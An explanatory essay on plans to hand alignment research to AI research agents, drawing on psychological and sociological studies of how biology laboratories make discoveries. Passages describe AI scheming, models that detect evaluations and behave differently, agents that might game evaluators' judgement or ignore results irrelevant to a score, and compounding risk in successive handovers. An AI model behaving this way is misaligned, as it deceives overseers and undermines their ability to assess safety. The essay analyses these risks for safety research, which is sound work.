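# What studies of how laboratories make discoveries imply for automating alignment research

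## Plans to automate alignment research, and why laboratory studies bear on them

Alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably act as people intend, and to find out whether they do. Most of it now concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Since 2022, several alignment researchers have proposed giving a growing share of the work to research agents, which are AI models that plan and run research tasks through software tools with little or no human help between steps. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published experiments with such agents in 2026 and calls them automated alignment researchers, or AARs.

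Alignment research includes very different tasks. Suppose a researcher wants to make a model less deceptive. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, count a model as deceptive when it states under pressure something it privately knows to be false, and public benchmarks such as MASK measure how often that happens. The researcher picks a training method, trains the model, runs the benchmark again and works out how much of the possible improvement the training achieved:

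closed fraction = (new score − starting score) / (perfect score − starting score)

A model that moves from 0.4 to 0.7 on a test with a maximum score of 1 has closed half the gap to that maximum. The researcher also checks that the training has not damaged the model's general abilities, and runs a held-out test that was not used in the work. Anyone who reads the results will agree on whether the score went up.

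Suppose a developer is about to release a far more capable model and wants to know whether a good score on that benchmark is any evidence about it. The new model might recognise that it is being tested, or mislead people in ways the benchmark's designers never considered. The developer cannot find out by giving the model a chance to do serious harm and watching what happens. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, describes a small example in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). While developing Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic found a training dataset that had made the model much more likely to notice when it was being evaluated. After Anthropic removed the dataset, the final model noticed less often and also misbehaved less. Leike's "best guess" was that such awareness played a minor part compared with real progress in alignment. He had to use judgement to reach that view, because a benchmark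 score could not have supplied it.

### The plan, step by step

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, describe a typical automation plan in order to criticise it. They work at the UK's AI Security Institute. They number the generations of agents, so that Agent N is the current one and Agent N+1 its more capable successor. The plan then runs like this:

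1. Developers build agents that can write code, run experiments, design evaluations and probe models for weaknesses. They confirm that these agents are not scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective.
2. Many copies of Agent N work with human researchers on techniques for aligning Agent N+1, and gather evidence about it.
3. The agents and researchers combine the evidence into an overall safety assessment of Agent N+1.
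4. If the assessment is good enough, the developers deploy Agent N+1, which joins the workforce that studies Agent N+2.
5. People delegate more of the research in each round, and hand over primary responsibility once agents outperform them at every relevant task.

An overall safety assessment is a judgement, drawn from all the available evidence, of how likely a new AI system is to be safe. Bowkis and colleagues treat it more narrowly as an estimate of the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming, given the evidence. They want the estimate to be calibrated, so that about 95 in 100 of the systems rated 95 per cent likely to be safe are safe. The assessment might be a structured argument, a risk report, a collection of experiments or one person's opinion. If Agent N+1 will itself do alignment research, the assessors must also judge whether people will be able to check its work well enough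 to assess the generation after it.

The logic resembles a proof by induction. Agent 0 must not be scheming, and each step up in capability must be small enough for the existing agents to manage the research. Small risks add up over successive handovers. If there were an independent 2 per cent chance of approving an unsafe successor at each of ten handovers, the chance of at least one failure would be about 18 per cent.

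Bowkis and colleagues sketch how people's work would change as the plan progresses. In an early round, agents raise scores on alignment metrics, build test environments and monitor other models, while people choose the targets and decide what the results mean. Later, the agents invent the metrics and draft the assessments, and people review the work much as a funding body reviews the output of a research grant. They also argue that the plan could produce false confidence even if no agent sabotaged it.

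### Who proposed it, and why

In 2022, while working at OpenAI, Leike proposed a version called a "minimum viable product" for alignment, an AI system just capable and trustworthy enough to speed up the research needed for stronger ones. In 2026 Leike still held that people need to build a model that does alignment research as well as they do and that they have good reason to trust, rather than align superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) themselves.

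Joe Carlsmith argues for aiming at this intermediate goal in *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025). An aligned superintelligence could do alignment research at least as well as top human experts, so building some system that can safely do so is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, and is probably much easier. If people could have built an aligned superintelligence unaided, they can build such a system, and will then have fast expert help with the remaining work. The argument compares the difficulty of the two tasks but doesn't show that either is achievable.

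Joshua Clymer described a concrete version of such a plan in the discussion of a 2025 essay, *How might we safely pass the buck to AI*. Developers would train an agent to simulate a top researcher working for three months. Copies of that agent would build and check a simulator of six months' work, copies of the six-month simulator would build one for a year, and so on, up to decades. Clymer thought errors might compound, but that faithful simulators would look out for them, perhaps by keeping a varied population whose members fail in different ways and so notice one another's failures. Clymer later called the scheme an illustration and did not expect it to be efficient.

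The reasons for automating alignment research are shortages of people and time. Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an Anthropic project, that they have far more promising research directions than researchers. People who work on well-specified problems have less time for vaguer and riskier questions. Agents also cost less than people. Chen and colleagues put the model fees for one AAR at about $4 an hour, while they paid human researchers $150 an hour.

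Time is short because AI developers are automating their own work. Carlsmith's worst scenarios are those in which AI labour speeds up the building of more capable systems while safety research still depends on slow and scarce human labour. *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (Anthropic, 2026) also argues that safety research has to keep pace. According to *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), models have become more aligned on several measures as they have grown more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes.

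Part of the plan was already routine by January 2026. Leike reported that Claude was writing almost all the research code in Anthropic's alignment work and doing most of the reading of model transcripts. In an informal poll, managers of alignment teams said they would give up 10 to 25 per cent of their staff to keep their AI assistants.

### Crisp tasks and hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks

How far automation can safely go depends on how well someone can check the result. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or raising a benchmark score, have clear criteria, so experts reliably agree on whether an answer is right. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, but some are still easy to supervise. For example, people can tell whether a picture contains a bus without being able to write down the rule. Bowkis and colleagues worry about hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, on which human judgement is also systematically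 flawed. These include deciding what a deception benchmark implies for a stronger model, choosing which lines of research deserve resources, and combining many partly overlapping results into an overall safety assessment.

A single job can combine well-defined tasks with ones that require judgement. An agent that probes a model for weaknesses must decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test situation, how to interpret an ambiguous response and what to report, even though its assignment seems well defined. Each choice affects the value of the result.

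Other sciences involve hard judgements too, and scientists often get them wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light waves travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether. They dropped the idea after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Physicists could correct this mistake because later experiments exposed it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research cannot count on such correction, because an over-optimistic assessment may lead a developer to deploy a misaligned system before anyone finds the error. Researchers therefore use proxies, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and have to judge how far the results apply to the system that would be deployed.

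Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent sceptic of such plans, argued to Clymer in the same online discussion that machine learning can produce an AI that solves problems when people can verify the solutions. People who cannot tell good alignment arguments from bad ones would instead train an AI to exploit the flaws in their judgement. He imagined a foundation with a mistaken forecast that holds essay contests on its own errors. Its judges always give the prize to a reassuring entry, so an AI trained on their verdicts would learn to reassure them. Clymer replied that developers could train agents to imitate how careful people revise their views when evidence arrives, rather than the views they hold now. That might work, but it assumes that good habits learned on checkable questions will carry over to uncheckable ones, which nobody can measure directly without a way to check the answers.

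Leike is more hopeful, though he concedes that Anthropic made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025 despite concentrating its research on supervising them. He argues that researchers have found ways to measure progress in several areas of alignment, and that they spend very little of their working time on decisions that call for taste. But the time these decisions take is a poor measure of their importance. Choosing a benchmark may take an afternoon, and a bad choice can waste or misdirect all the work agents then do to raise the score.

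### Three types of alignment work

In *Three types of automated alignment work* (Forethought, 2026), Owen Cotton-Barratt divides automated alignment work into three types by purpose. Empirical research means designing and running experiments, given some notion of what the researchers are aiming for. Conceptual research means improving that notion, including the choice of what to measure. Direct work means making a particular AI system more aligned, for instance by auditing its training data or supervising it during training. Cotton-Barratt compares empirical research to science and direct work to engineering.

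Finding out which training methods lower a model's score on a deception benchmark is empirical research. Applying the best method to a model before its release is direct work. Deciding whether the benchmark captures the kind of deception that matters is conceptual, though currently the same people often do it in the same project. Cotton-Barratt separates benchmark design from empirical research because it is often the hardest part, and agents could plausibly take over everything else first.

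Cotton-Barratt expects the automation of empirical alignment research to arrive without special effort, because the abilities it needs are largely those needed for making AI more capable, and would instead put effort into specifying better things to measure. Leike drew a similar distinction in AXRP's podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). He expected machine learning as a whole to get good at designing and running experiments, and thought the distinctive job for alignment researchers was to automate the decisions about what to do next, from the choice of direction down to the next script to run.

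Carlsmith reaches a compatible view by looking at how well people evaluate research. Carlsmith argues that they do it well when progress can be measured by a number, fairly well in experimental science, where they can test predictions, and poorly in fields such as philosophy and futurism, where they can only think and argue. Carlsmith would therefore automate empirical alignment research first and use it to test ways of evaluating conceptual research. But Carlsmith thinks that combining diverse results into an accurate judgement of risk would still be partly conceptual work.

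### From human laboratories to research agents

Psychologists and sociologists have studied how scientists make discoveries, and much of what they describe is work other than running experiments. Scientists notice unexpected findings (results that differ from their predictions) and decide which to pursue. They use one case to understand another. Colleagues with different training contribute different steps of a single inference. Scientists also rely on tacit knowledge, which is skill they have not written down and perhaps cannot.

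If discoveries depend on these activities, a research programme that loses them may discover less, or miss the findings that would overturn its own assumptions. Agents might be unable to do them, or developers might organise the work in a way that gives agents no occasion to. In the experiments of Chen and colleagues, five agents running on the same Claude model work on each problem in parallel. They share a forum and a leaderboard, and each begins every attempt in a fresh session, with a memory file of what it has tried. To prevent cheating, the agents never see the benchmark's test examples. This is sensible, but it also means that no agent can notice and question a strange answer in the test data.

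Alignment research may suffer more from such losses than other fields because, as Bowkis and colleagues argue, a missed warning may not surface safely later. However, it is far from certain that findings about people apply to machines. Some habits of human laboratories may only make up for human limits. People hold meetings partly because nobody can read everything their colleagues have done, but agents can search one another's complete records. Agents also change quickly, so a weakness found in one generation may be gone from the next.

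One could also object that a machine may reach the same result by another route. Wen and colleagues doubt that agents need research taste, the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing. If taste means only picking directions that turn out well, trying many different ones could replace it. Leike suggests letting models test even ideas that a person with better taste would skip, then filtering the findings and repeating the most interesting experiments many times. Agents can also record all their failed attempts, which human scientists rarely publish.

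This objection is strong where people can check the result. A proof is valid however its author found it, and a gain that holds up on fresh tests is useful even if no one had an insight. But on hard-to-supervise tasks, people judge a result partly by how the researchers reached it. Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it, and notes that researchers often have good evidence that a human colleague is honestly trying to get things right. Such evidence may be harder to get about an AI. Unfamiliar methods also make it harder for reviewers to judge a result by the process behind it. Wen and colleagues themselves expect agents rewarded only for outcomes to produce ideas that are hard to verify, and suggest training agents to keep their work understandable. Human laboratories are therefore worth studying both for what helps scientists make discoveries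 and for what gives their colleagues reason to believe them.

The evidence comes from several methods with different strengths. Psychologists who record laboratory meetings capture reasoning as it happens, before people misremember it or tidy it up for publication, but they capture only what people say aloud. Observers who stay in a laboratory for months or years can see manual skill, routine and distrust of instruments, most of which do not appear in transcripts. Case histories follow one discovery closely enough to show which steps it depended on. Historians mostly choose discoveries that succeeded, so they cannot tell how often the same steps produced no discovery.

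Publication statistics cover thousands or millions of papers and can show which ways of working correlate with later influence, but seldom what caused it. Experiments can isolate a cause because the investigator changes one condition and holds the rest fixed, but they usually use a problem much smaller than real research. Formal models, which are equations or simulations of a community of researchers, show what follows from stated assumptions, such as how readily a group settles on a wrong answer when its members share their results. The other methods are needed to test whether real scientists or AI agents fit those assumptions.

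## What recordings of laboratory meetings show

Scientists often cannot say afterwards how they reached a result, so the psychologist Kevin Dunbar recorded them while they were still working it out. In the early 1990s, during a sabbatical (at Stanford, according to The Transmitter's *In memoriam*, 2026), he followed four molecular biology laboratories for a year. He taped their weekly meetings, where one member presented new results and the others questioned them. Much of what people now repeat about surprise, analogy and argument in science comes from those tapes.

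Dunbar chose the laboratories by consulting scientists in the field, one of them a Nobel laureate, and searching the literature until he had a list of six internationally known laboratory heads at one American university (*How scientists think*, 1997). All six agreed to take part, and he picked four after interviewing them about their plans. They ran groups of seven to 31 people, who studied either how organisms develop or how viruses, bacteria and parasites cause disease.

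He spent the first four months sitting in the laboratories, reading drafts and attending whatever meetings he could. He found that new ideas often arose at the weekly meeting, and that notebooks and later interviews left out many of the steps. From then on, he interviewed the presenter before each meeting, asking what hypotheses they held, what they thought the data meant and what they would do next. He recorded the meeting, then interviewed the presenter again to find out what had changed. By the end of the year he had followed 19 projects. He had picked projects that were new or about to start, so nobody knew in advance which would succeed.

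Transcribers trained in molecular biology typed up the tapes, and coders divided the talk into statements, each about as long as a clause. They labelled each statement by what the speaker was doing, such as generalising from data, drawing a deduction or comparing two organisms, and independent coders checked the labels. The counts omit anything people worked out in a chat at the bench.

### Analogies from nearby cases

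Writers on creativity had often described scientific analogies as links between remote subjects. The physicist Ernest Rutherford supposedly pictured electrons circling a nucleus as planets circle the sun, and the chemist August Kekulé supposedly found the ring structure of benzene by thinking of a snake. Dunbar checked this description against 16 meetings, four from each laboratory. He counted a remark as an analogy only if the speaker used another body of knowledge to explain something or to change an idea about it, not if the speaker merely said that two things were alike. He found 99 analogies, about six per meeting, and sorted them by purpose and by how distant the two cases were.

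| Purpose of the analogy | Same organism | Another organism | Outside biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form a hypothesis | 3 | 20 | 0 |
| Design an experiment | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| Repair an experiment | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Explain something | 23 | 20 | 2 |
| Total | 40 | 57 | 2 |

Almost all the analogies were near ones, meaning that both cases came from biology. In one of the two distant analogies, a scientist compared the polymerase chain reaction, which copies a stretch of DNA over and over, to a monkey that eventually types Shakespeare. He was warning a colleague that a handful of correct molecules might be luck. Dunbar had two other distant analogies elsewhere in his recordings, and in all four cases the speaker was explaining something to the group. Dunbar suspects that the famous examples served the same purpose, since some historians now doubt that the solar system or the snake had any part in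 the discoveries.

The counts are too small to rule out distant analogy. None of the 23 analogies that led to a hypothesis came from outside biology, but if the 23 were independent, the result would still be compatible with a true rate of about one in eight. A comparison that changes a field once in a decade would probably not turn up in 16 meetings. The result also depends on what counts as distant. Dunbar's example of an analogy to another organism compares a gene in malaria to a similar gene in clams, which a malaria specialist might not consider close.

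When scientists drew an analogy between two cases in the same organism, they usually remembered a particular experiment (31 of 40 times), and 22 of those experiments came from their own laboratory. When they drew an analogy to another organism, they seldom remembered a particular case (6 of 57 times) and more often used a computer (31 times). They sequenced their gene and searched a database for genes with similar sequences. If someone already knew what a matching gene did, they inferred that their own gene might do the same. They also borrowed the methods that earlier researchers had used on the matching gene. The searches supplied an experimental method 17 times and a biological mechanism 10 times, and in the other four cases they pointed to problems with a method.

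So a machine was already doing part of the creative work in these laboratories more than 30 years ago. In psychology experiments, people struggle to think of useful cases from outside the problem they are given. The database found such cases for the biologists, who then had to judge whether the resemblance meant anything. Dunbar expected databases to help other fields in the same way if those fields stored their knowledge by its structure. Research agents can search far more text than any biologist could in 1992, but alignment research has no equivalent of a genetic sequence to search by. Two models may misbehave for the same reason while the papers about them use different words and measures.

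The comparisons scientists find can also mislead them. *Scientific Thinking and Reasoning* (Dunbar and Klahr, 2012), a review of the field, mentions a case that the historian Evelyn Fox Keller described. Biologists compared the activity of a slime mould to the pulsing of a lighthouse, and the comparison misled them for years.

### What scientists did with surprises

Dunbar and his graduate student Lisa Baker examined unexpected findings in four meetings of the largest laboratory, which worked on immunology. The fullest account is a master's thesis, Baker (1994), in *How Scientists Reason*. Two postdocs (researchers who have recently finished a doctorate) presented twice each and together reported 70 experimental conditions. A condition is one arm of an experiment, such as the mice that received a treatment or the mice that did not.

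Dunbar's chapter classifies the results of 70 conditions as 22 expected, 18 unexpected and 30 exploratory, meaning that the presenter had made no prediction. Baker's thesis covers the same conditions but counts 27 results as unexpected and 21 as exploratory or unclear. For nine of Baker's unexpected results, the presenter had no hypothesis or the coders could not tell whether there was one. That matches the difference between the two counts, so the chapter probably classified these nine as exploratory. A scientist can be surprised without a hypothesis, because people also form expectations from experience with a procedure. Surprises made up 26% or 39% of the results, depending on the count.

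The group talked about unexpected findings far more than about results that came out as planned. Baker recorded an interaction whenever someone other than the presenter spoke up, and counted 176 about unexpected findings and 23 about expected ones. These totals overstate the contrast a little, since an exchange about two conditions counted twice. Group members also produced 91 stretches of reasoning about unexpected findings and only 4 about expected ones, but a few findings drew most of the discussion and many drew none, so the difference was not statistically significant in Baker's test. The presenters were more consistent, and reasoned more about their unexpected findings even before anyone asked.

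Most of this reasoning used the unexpected findings to build theory. Baker counted 161 stretches of reasoning that did this and 18 that tried to explain a finding away, for instance by arguing that someone had carried out the procedure wrongly. Fourteen of the 27 unexpected findings led someone to propose a new hypothesis, while none of the expected findings did.

Some surprises fitted the presenter's hypothesis. For example, one scientist predicted that a molecule would protect animals from radiation and found that it protected them much better than he had expected. Other surprises contradicted the hypothesis. Scientists proposed new hypotheses after 8 of the 10 inconsistent findings and 4 of the 8 consistent ones, but in so small a sample this difference could easily be due to chance. The clearest pattern was that they proposed a new hypothesis after all 6 surprises that both contradicted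 the hypothesis and came from a condition other than a control (a condition run for comparison), but after only 8 of the 21 other surprises. Baker made this comparison after two simpler ones had failed to show a reliable difference, so it needs to be tested on a second sample.

The scientists ignored surprises only early in a project, when a result conflicted only with an auxiliary assumption, meaning something they had assumed in order to get the experiment working. They did attend to early surprises about the central assumptions of their field, and late in a project they attended to both kinds. Dunbar gives no counts for this pattern. It is plausible because new procedures often go wrong, but Baker points out that a similar habit with controls can backfire. A strange control result may mean that the experiment did not work, in which case every conclusion from it is suspect. Suppose an alignment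 researcher trains one model to be more honest, leaves a second model untouched for comparison, and finds that the untouched model's honesty score has risen too. The rise might mean that the benchmark is unreliable, but the researcher could easily dismiss it as noise.

The scientists also dropped surprises that did not serve their goals. One of them did not pursue a finding with broad theoretical implications because he wanted to find a cure for a disease. Other findings were dropped because nobody at the meeting could think of anything to say about them. Baker does not treat this as a failing. Over a third of the findings were unexpected, and following up each one would have produced more, so the laboratory had to choose which to pursue. But research agents usually receive a narrower goal than finding a cure. An agent whose task is to raise one score has a reason to ignore any result that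 doesn't help to raise it, even one that might interest a person reading the log.

### Are most results unexpected?

Dunbar's work is best known for the claim that more than half of all results surprise the scientists who obtain them. A *Wired* article spread the claim widely. The article's figures, as quoted in Foresight Institute's *Learning from science*, are above 50 per cent overall and above 75 per cent in some laboratories. Dunbar and Klahr repeat "over 50%" for all four laboratories, and so does Dunbar in *The Biology Of Physics*, but neither source gives the counts.

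The counts come from the other three laboratories. *Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind* (Fugelsang, Stein and colleagues, 2004), which Dunbar co-wrote, analysed 12 of their meetings. These covered 165 experiments with 417 results, of which 223 (53 per cent) were inconsistent with the scientists' predictions. The paper sorts every result as consistent or inconsistent and has no exploratory category.

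That explains most of the apparent conflict with the immunology laboratory. There, unexpected findings made up 26 or 39 per cent of all results, but 45 or 55 per cent of those for which the presenter had made a prediction. Across all four laboratories, the figure is between 49 and 54 per cent, depending on how one treats the exploratory results and the nine doubtful cases, so it is fair to say that these scientists' predictions failed about half the time. The figure of 75 per cent for some laboratories may also be right, but one cannot confirm it from the published counts, which combine the three laboratories.

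Turning a failed prediction into a discovery takes further work. At first the scientists blamed the method for 196 of the 223 inconsistent results, suspecting problems such as the wrong incubation temperature, and offered a theoretical explanation for only 27. They followed up 154 of the results by repeating the experiment unchanged, changing the method or running similar controls, and got the inconsistent result again in 84 cases. They were then more willing to question their theories, giving theoretical explanations for 51 of the 84 and methodological ones for 33.

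About one result in eight therefore recurred when the experiment was repeated and led the scientists to rethink their theory. These 51 results come closest to anomalies in the strict sense, meaning results that conflict with an accepted idea and do not come from a faulty procedure. Citing "more than half" as the rate of anomalies in science overstates it about fourfold.

The two studies seem to disagree about how scientists first react. Baker found that scientists rarely explained findings away, whereas Fugelsang and colleagues found that they blamed the method 88 per cent of the time. This may be partly because the studies measured different things. Fugelsang and colleagues recorded one initial explanation for each finding, while Baker counted every stretch of reasoning, so a few findings that the group discussed at length could outweigh many that someone dismissed in a sentence. Baker also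 chose one of the two presenters because a major discovery took place at one of that presenter's meetings, and the discussion that day was presumably unusual.

Dunbar has described the pattern more strongly than the counts support. According to an undated report in Times Higher Education, he told an audience that his team never saw scientists propose a theory from one unexpected finding. Judging by the 27 immediate theoretical explanations, they seem to have done so occasionally, at least if modest revisions count. He also told *Wired* that scientists "often choose badly" when they decide which surprises to pursue. He may be right, but recordings can't establish it, because nobody knows what the neglected findings would have led to. According to the Foresight Institute's commentary, by contrast, most odd results come from quirks of the equipment, and scientists are usually right to ignore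 them.

Follow-up experiments separated the quirks from the interesting results in these laboratories. Agents should be good at running them, since they can repeat an experiment on a language model overnight without having to grow new cells. But an exact rerun would reproduce any error in the code. The biologists often also changed the method or added controls. Dunbar and Klahr describe how the biologists built many conditions into an experiment from the start so that they could tell where in the causal chain a surprise had arisen.

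### Scientists and students

These results were surprising given decades of psychology experiments in which people seemed to seek evidence for their own ideas and neglect evidence against them. Psychologists call this tendency confirmation bias. The classic example is Peter Wason's number task, from 1960. The experimenter tells a participant that the sequence 2, 4, 6 follows a rule, and the participant proposes other sequences to discover it. Most people guess "even numbers increasing by two", try sequences such as 8, 10, 12, hear that each one fits, and announce the wrong answer. The actual rule is that the numbers increase.

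Baker's thesis draws on a reply from the psychologists Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha, who argued that testing cases you expect to fit is a poor strategy in Wason's task only because the true rule is broader than the guess. If the true rule were narrower, some of those cases would fail and expose the mistake. Real scientists also know their subject, work on a problem for months and have colleagues who object. Dunbar's scientists ignored surprises only early in a project, when little was at stake for their theories. He noticed that this resembles the position of a volunteer an hour into an experiment.

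He argued for studying the same question in both settings, and borrowed two terms from biology for them. *In vivo* research observes scientists at work, and *in vitro* research isolates one feature of their reasoning in a controlled experiment. Fugelsang and colleagues followed this approach. They asked 32 people to judge whether a red pill made patients happy. Each participant first read an account that made the effect plausible, made it implausible or took no position. The participant then saw 40 patients one at a time, some of whom had taken the red pill and others a blue one. The strength of the evidence was the difference between two probabilities:

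ΔP = P(happy, given the red pill) − P(happy, given the blue pill)

The experimenters set ΔP at 0.7 for strong evidence and 0.3 for weak evidence, and asked for a rating from 1 to 5 after every ten patients. Strong evidence raised the average rating by about 2.0 points over weak evidence when the theory was plausible, but by only 1.3 points when it was implausible. The participants discounted good data that clashed with what they had read. They did this less as they saw more patients, and by the fortieth the experimenters could no longer detect a reliable effect of the theory on how people used the evidence. The scientists had similarly doubted a strange result the first time and taken it seriously when it recurred. In the experiment, unlike on the tapes, the researchers knew how strong the evidence was, so they could see that people were undervaluing it.

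In many earlier experiments on analogy, participants matched cases by surface features and missed the deeper relations between them. Dunbar and Blanchette (2001), in *The in vivo/in vitro approach to cognition*, found that scientists at meetings often used deeper, structural similarities. Dunbar and Blanchette then found the same in experiments with ordinary participants, provided that the participants came up with the analogies themselves or worked with complex scenarios. So some of the apparent gap between scientists and students came from the tasks that psychologists had set. Dunbar and Klahr also report that scientists relied on surface features when they wanted to repair an experiment and on relations when they wanted a hypothesis. Anyone testing an AI agent's use of analogy should expect the results to depend on the task too.

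### Arguments that changed the conclusion

The presenter's first interpretation often changed during the meeting. Dunbar analysed one talk in which a postdoc in an HIV laboratory drew 11 general conclusions about how the virus works from five sets of findings. His colleagues changed seven of the conclusions, narrowing three, broadening one, replacing two and rejecting one. Dunbar says that such challenges were common in all four laboratories, though he gives figures only for this talk.

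Colleagues also completed each other's arguments. In the HIV laboratory, 30 per cent of inferences were distributed reasoning, in which one person supplied one premise and someone else supplied another. More than two people took part in 12 per cent. Dunbar thinks this helps because many general conclusions can fit the same data, and a person working alone has trouble thinking of more than one. Colleagues who know slightly different things see different possibilities.

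In many experiments on brainstorming, however, groups have produced no more new ideas than the same number of people working separately. Dunbar replies that those groups consisted of strangers given an arbitrary problem, whereas members of a laboratory share goals and background knowledge. This is a reasonable explanation, but his recordings cannot test it. They show that colleagues changed seven of the 11 conclusions, but not whether the new versions were closer to the truth. Dunbar and Klahr also acknowledge that whole groups of scientists can share a confirmation bias, citing the controversy over cold fusion.

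xcorr's blog post *how real science labs work* (2014) quotes long passages from an earlier account by Dunbar (1995). In that account, scientists changed their ideas substantially when a result surprised them, they did not believe it was an error, and others in the group disputed their interpretation. Questions helped because they made the presenter think about the research at another level. Less experienced scientists held on to a hypothesis longer than experienced ones.

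In the same account, Dunbar gives his most quoted advice, that members of a laboratory should have different but overlapping backgrounds. He contrasts mixed groups with laboratories whose members all knew the same things. When the uniform groups ran into trouble, they adjusted the experiment, raising the temperature or varying a concentration until something worked, rather than looking for analogies. This resembles hill-climbing by identical agents, and several copies of one model working on the same problem might behave similarly.

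This is only an anecdote, though, because the four laboratories also differed in size, subject and leadership, so they cannot show what effect diversity had. Dunbar's 1997 chapter also includes no measure of diversity. Later retellings depart from his account. *Kevin Dunbar*, an online summary of one of his talks, reports that the more successful laboratories used "long-distance" analogies, and gives the example of the biologist François Jacob getting an idea about genes from a child's toy train. Dunbar's own counts contain almost no analogies of that kind. The two accounts can agree if "long-distance" means an analogy to another organism, but then the toy train is a poor example.

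### A discovery on tape

Scientists made a discovery during one of the recorded meetings. In his account, Dunbar disguised the diseases and mechanisms to keep the laboratory anonymous, but he preserved the order of the reasoning.

A postdoc in the immunology laboratory was studying how B-cells, a type of immune cell, cause an autoimmune disease, in which the body attacks its own tissue. The project relied on analogies between similar diseases in hamsters, rabbits and people. He worked with hamsters because the laboratory already used them and had facilities for studying the disease that few others had. In one experiment he compared B-cells that cause disease in the heart with B-cells that cause disease in the joints. The heart and joints normally keep B-cells out, and researchers had only ever found each kind in its own organ. Everyone therefore assumed that each kind was drawn to a particular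 organ and caused disease there. The postdoc instead found both kinds in both the heart and the joints.

The head of the laboratory asked how this could happen, and the postdoc said he didn't know. The head then asked a narrower question, which was what the two kinds of cell had in common that would let them both into the heart. The postdoc recalled another lab member's experiments and inferred from them that both kinds carried the same chemical modification. Several people built on this until they had a causal explanation, but it left other parts of the data unexplained, so they started again.

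In this second round they dropped the assumption that one mechanism did everything. They proposed that one mechanism lets a B-cell into an organ and another starts the disease, and they suggested what each might be. Another postdoc compared the new model with the human disease, and the group adjusted it to fit. Their explanation now covered all three diseases and had consequences for many others. People shouted with excitement. Someone then drew one more analogy, comparing the laboratory's methods with a rival's to explain why the rival had missed the discovery.

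Dunbar concludes that the group made the discovery through many small changes of several kinds, and all the analogies were near ones. The group separated two things that everyone had treated as one. Alignment researchers may need to make a similar distinction when a model scores well on an honesty test, because it could do so by being honest or by recognising the test. The head's second question was also important because it turned "I don't know" into a question the postdoc could answer. We can't tell from one case whether he would have worked it out alone a week later.

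Dunbar asked him how he had made the discovery, first a week afterwards and then after one, three and nine months. He never mentioned the analogies that had come up at the meeting, or that other people had supplied parts of the argument. Without the tape, a history of the discovery would have left both out. Agents have an advantage because their sessions leave a written log, but the log is useful as a history only to the extent that the agent's written reasoning reflects what produced its answer.

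### No ordinary laboratories for comparison

Dunbar chose to record only famous laboratories, so the tapes cannot show that analogy, attention to surprises or argument made these four successful. Less productive groups may do all the same things. Dunbar found the same kinds of reasoning in routine work as in discoveries, and thinks that these scientists stood out because they took on difficult, risky problems alongside safer ones, but he had no comparison group for testing that explanation either.

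A rough comparison of the four laboratories gives little support to the idea that more analogies mean more discoveries. One laboratory used 31 analogies in its four meetings, and all four of the projects that Dunbar followed there led to important publications. Another used 30, but of the two projects he analysed there, one failed to reach its main goal and the other made minimal progress. The HIV laboratory used only 13, yet its work was leading to a new model of part of the virus's activity. Four laboratories are far too few to rule out a connection, but a strong one ought to have been easier to see.

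The statistics are also less solid than they look because the 99 analogies come from 16 meetings of four groups at one university, and people at a meeting respond to one another. Baker acknowledges that the findings in the thesis are not independent, although the tests assume they are. Dunbar reports seeing similar reasoning in biology laboratories at other universities and among doctors discussing patients, which supports the general picture but not the exact percentages.

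### Later recordings

Psychologists have since recorded scientists in other fields. Susan Trickett, Gregory Trafton and Christian Schunn, in *How Do Scientists Respond to Anomalies?* (2009), compared physicists with meteorologists. All of them noticed anomalies in their data and tried to deal with them, but their methods depended on their field and experience. The physicists tended to run a mental simulation, imagining how a process would unfold if some explanation were true. The expert meteorologists tended to alter the image in their minds, while novice meteorologists did neither and compared one image with another. Dunbar's biologists, with their colleagues and gene databases, are therefore one example of how scientists handle a surprise, and other fields may need other methods.

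Susannah Paletz, Joel Chan and Schunn studied disagreement on a larger scale in *Uncovering Uncertainty Through Disagreement* (2016), using 11 hours of conversation among scientists on NASA's Mars Exploration Rover mission, recorded during its first 90 days. They marked every brief disagreement and every expression of uncertainty, then looked at which tended to follow which. The group expressed more uncertainty after people disagreed about plans for the rover and, early in the mission, after they disagreed about the science.

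This suggests a use for disagreement that Dunbar's counts do not capture. After arguing, the rover teams became more open about what they didn't know, whereas Dunbar's scientists came away with different conclusions. The study did not measure whether the rover teams were right to be less sure, and a team could voice doubts after an argument just to be polite. Still, an overall safety assessment should include a realistic estimate of its own uncertainty, and a team of agents that seldom disagree would have fewer occasions to notice that they are overconfident.

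## What long-term observers of laboratories found about skill and doubt

Sociologists and philosophers have spent months or years in laboratories to find what recordings of meetings miss, watching people handle equipment, write papers and question one another. They call such a study an ethnography, a term from anthropology for an account of a community by someone who has spent time in it. But the best-known work on scientific skill began with interviews and short visits.

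### A laser that nobody built from the instructions

In 1970 Harry Collins, then a master's student in sociology, wandered round the laboratories of the University of Essex looking for a thesis topic. According to Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), he settled on a group that was trying to copy a new kind of laser. The TEA (transversely excited atmospheric) laser, which a Canadian defence laboratory had announced early that year, used very short electrical pulses to work at a much higher gas pressure than earlier gas lasers. For *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), he interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to, and later at five in North America.

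Someone who had already built the simplest version of the laser could make another in a few days. But nobody Collins spoke to had built a working one from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had all learned from another laboratory with a working laser, through visits, phone calls or a new member of staff.

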